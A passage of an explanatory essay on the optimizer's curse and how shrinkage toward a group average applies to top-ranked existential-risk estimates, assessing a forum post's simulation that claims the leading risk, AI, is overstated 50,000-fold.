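| 1 | None |
| 3 | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 4.7 times |
| 30 | 7.7 times |
| 100 | 12 times |

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The mistake is to believe the estimate for the chosen option. The choice itself may still be good, as Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Builders who bid for a contract face a similar problem, because the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

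The optimizer's curse weakens when the true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the largest risk. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. The original paper, which explained why people should be sceptical of calculations, gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, making the curse look weaker than it is.

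The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for its group. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors and τ is that of the true values, both in logarithms, the share of an estimate's distance from the average that should remain is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose similar dangers average 0.1% and the top estimate is 5%. If the true risks vary as much as the errors in the estimates, the top estimate should move halfway to the average on a logarithmic scale, to 0.7%. If the true risks vary twice as much as the errors, it should fall only to 2.3%. As with correcting for overconfidence, nobody knows the right average or the true spread.

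Carlsmith studied one risk rather than picking the highest from a list. But he and his readers paid attention to AI partly because other people had already ranked it near the top, so the curse could have affected his estimate through theirs.

### Is the top estimate 50,000 times too high?

One forum post argues that the curse makes the top existential risk look more than 50,000 times as likely as it is. If this applied to Carlsmith's 5%, the real figure would be one in a million. The post simulates a researcher who assesses 100 threats. The true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold increase in danger makes a threat ten times rarer. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about a third are wrong by a factor of more than 100. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overstated the top threat by a median factor of about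 60,000.

This result is easy to check. If the true risks roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average overstatement in orders of magnitude is

z × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where z is 2.51 for 100 threats and 1.54 for ten. In the post σ is 2, while τ is only about 0.43, which gives an overstatement of 80,000 times, close to the simulation. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Overstatement of the top threat |
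|---|---|
| As in the post | 80,000 times |
| True risks as widely spread as the errors | 3,500 times |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 2,500 times |
| Ten threats instead of 100 | 1,000 times |
| Ten threats, errors of one order of magnitude, true risks spread over two | 5 times |

The weakest assumption is the narrow spread of true risks. In the model, 90% of threats have a true risk between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, and in 999 runs out of 1,000 no threat has a true risk above 1%, so a 5% estimate is almost certainly a mistake before anyone looks at the evidence for it. The author defends this choice because earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks follow similar curves. But those curves compare large and small events of one kind, so they provide little evidence about how the risk from asteroids compares with the risk from AI. The author concedes this and considers it the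 most likely place for the argument to fail.

The errors are probably not independent either, judging by the correlated estimates in the 2022 tournament. An error that raises every estimate equally weakens the curse because it doesn't affect the ranking, but it still leaves all the estimates wrong. The error size is also a guess based on how widely experts disagree, and their real errors could be smaller or larger.

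Another objection is that if errors this large were independent, a different threat would top each new list, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war repeatedly lead. The post replies that researchers in this field influence one another, so one early overestimate could have spread. That is possible, but the tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, also attributed a large share of their total extinction risk to AI. This is only modest evidence against the reply, because they had read many of the same arguments.

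The post is more convincing about speculative risks. When half of the threats had errors of one order of magnitude and the other half had errors of two, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although the well-understood threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's published estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so a gap of that size could come from greater uncertainty alone. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes corrections of this kind. It cut one estimate of the benefits of deworming children by a factor of about eight because the evidence depended heavily on a single trial. The post's search for similar corrections in published estimates of existential risk found none.

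The formula for flawed arguments applies to this argument too. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the simulation is right and the risk from AI is one in a million, but would otherwise accept Carlsmith's 5%. Their overall estimate should be 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the simulation's figure and a tenth of Carlsmith's.
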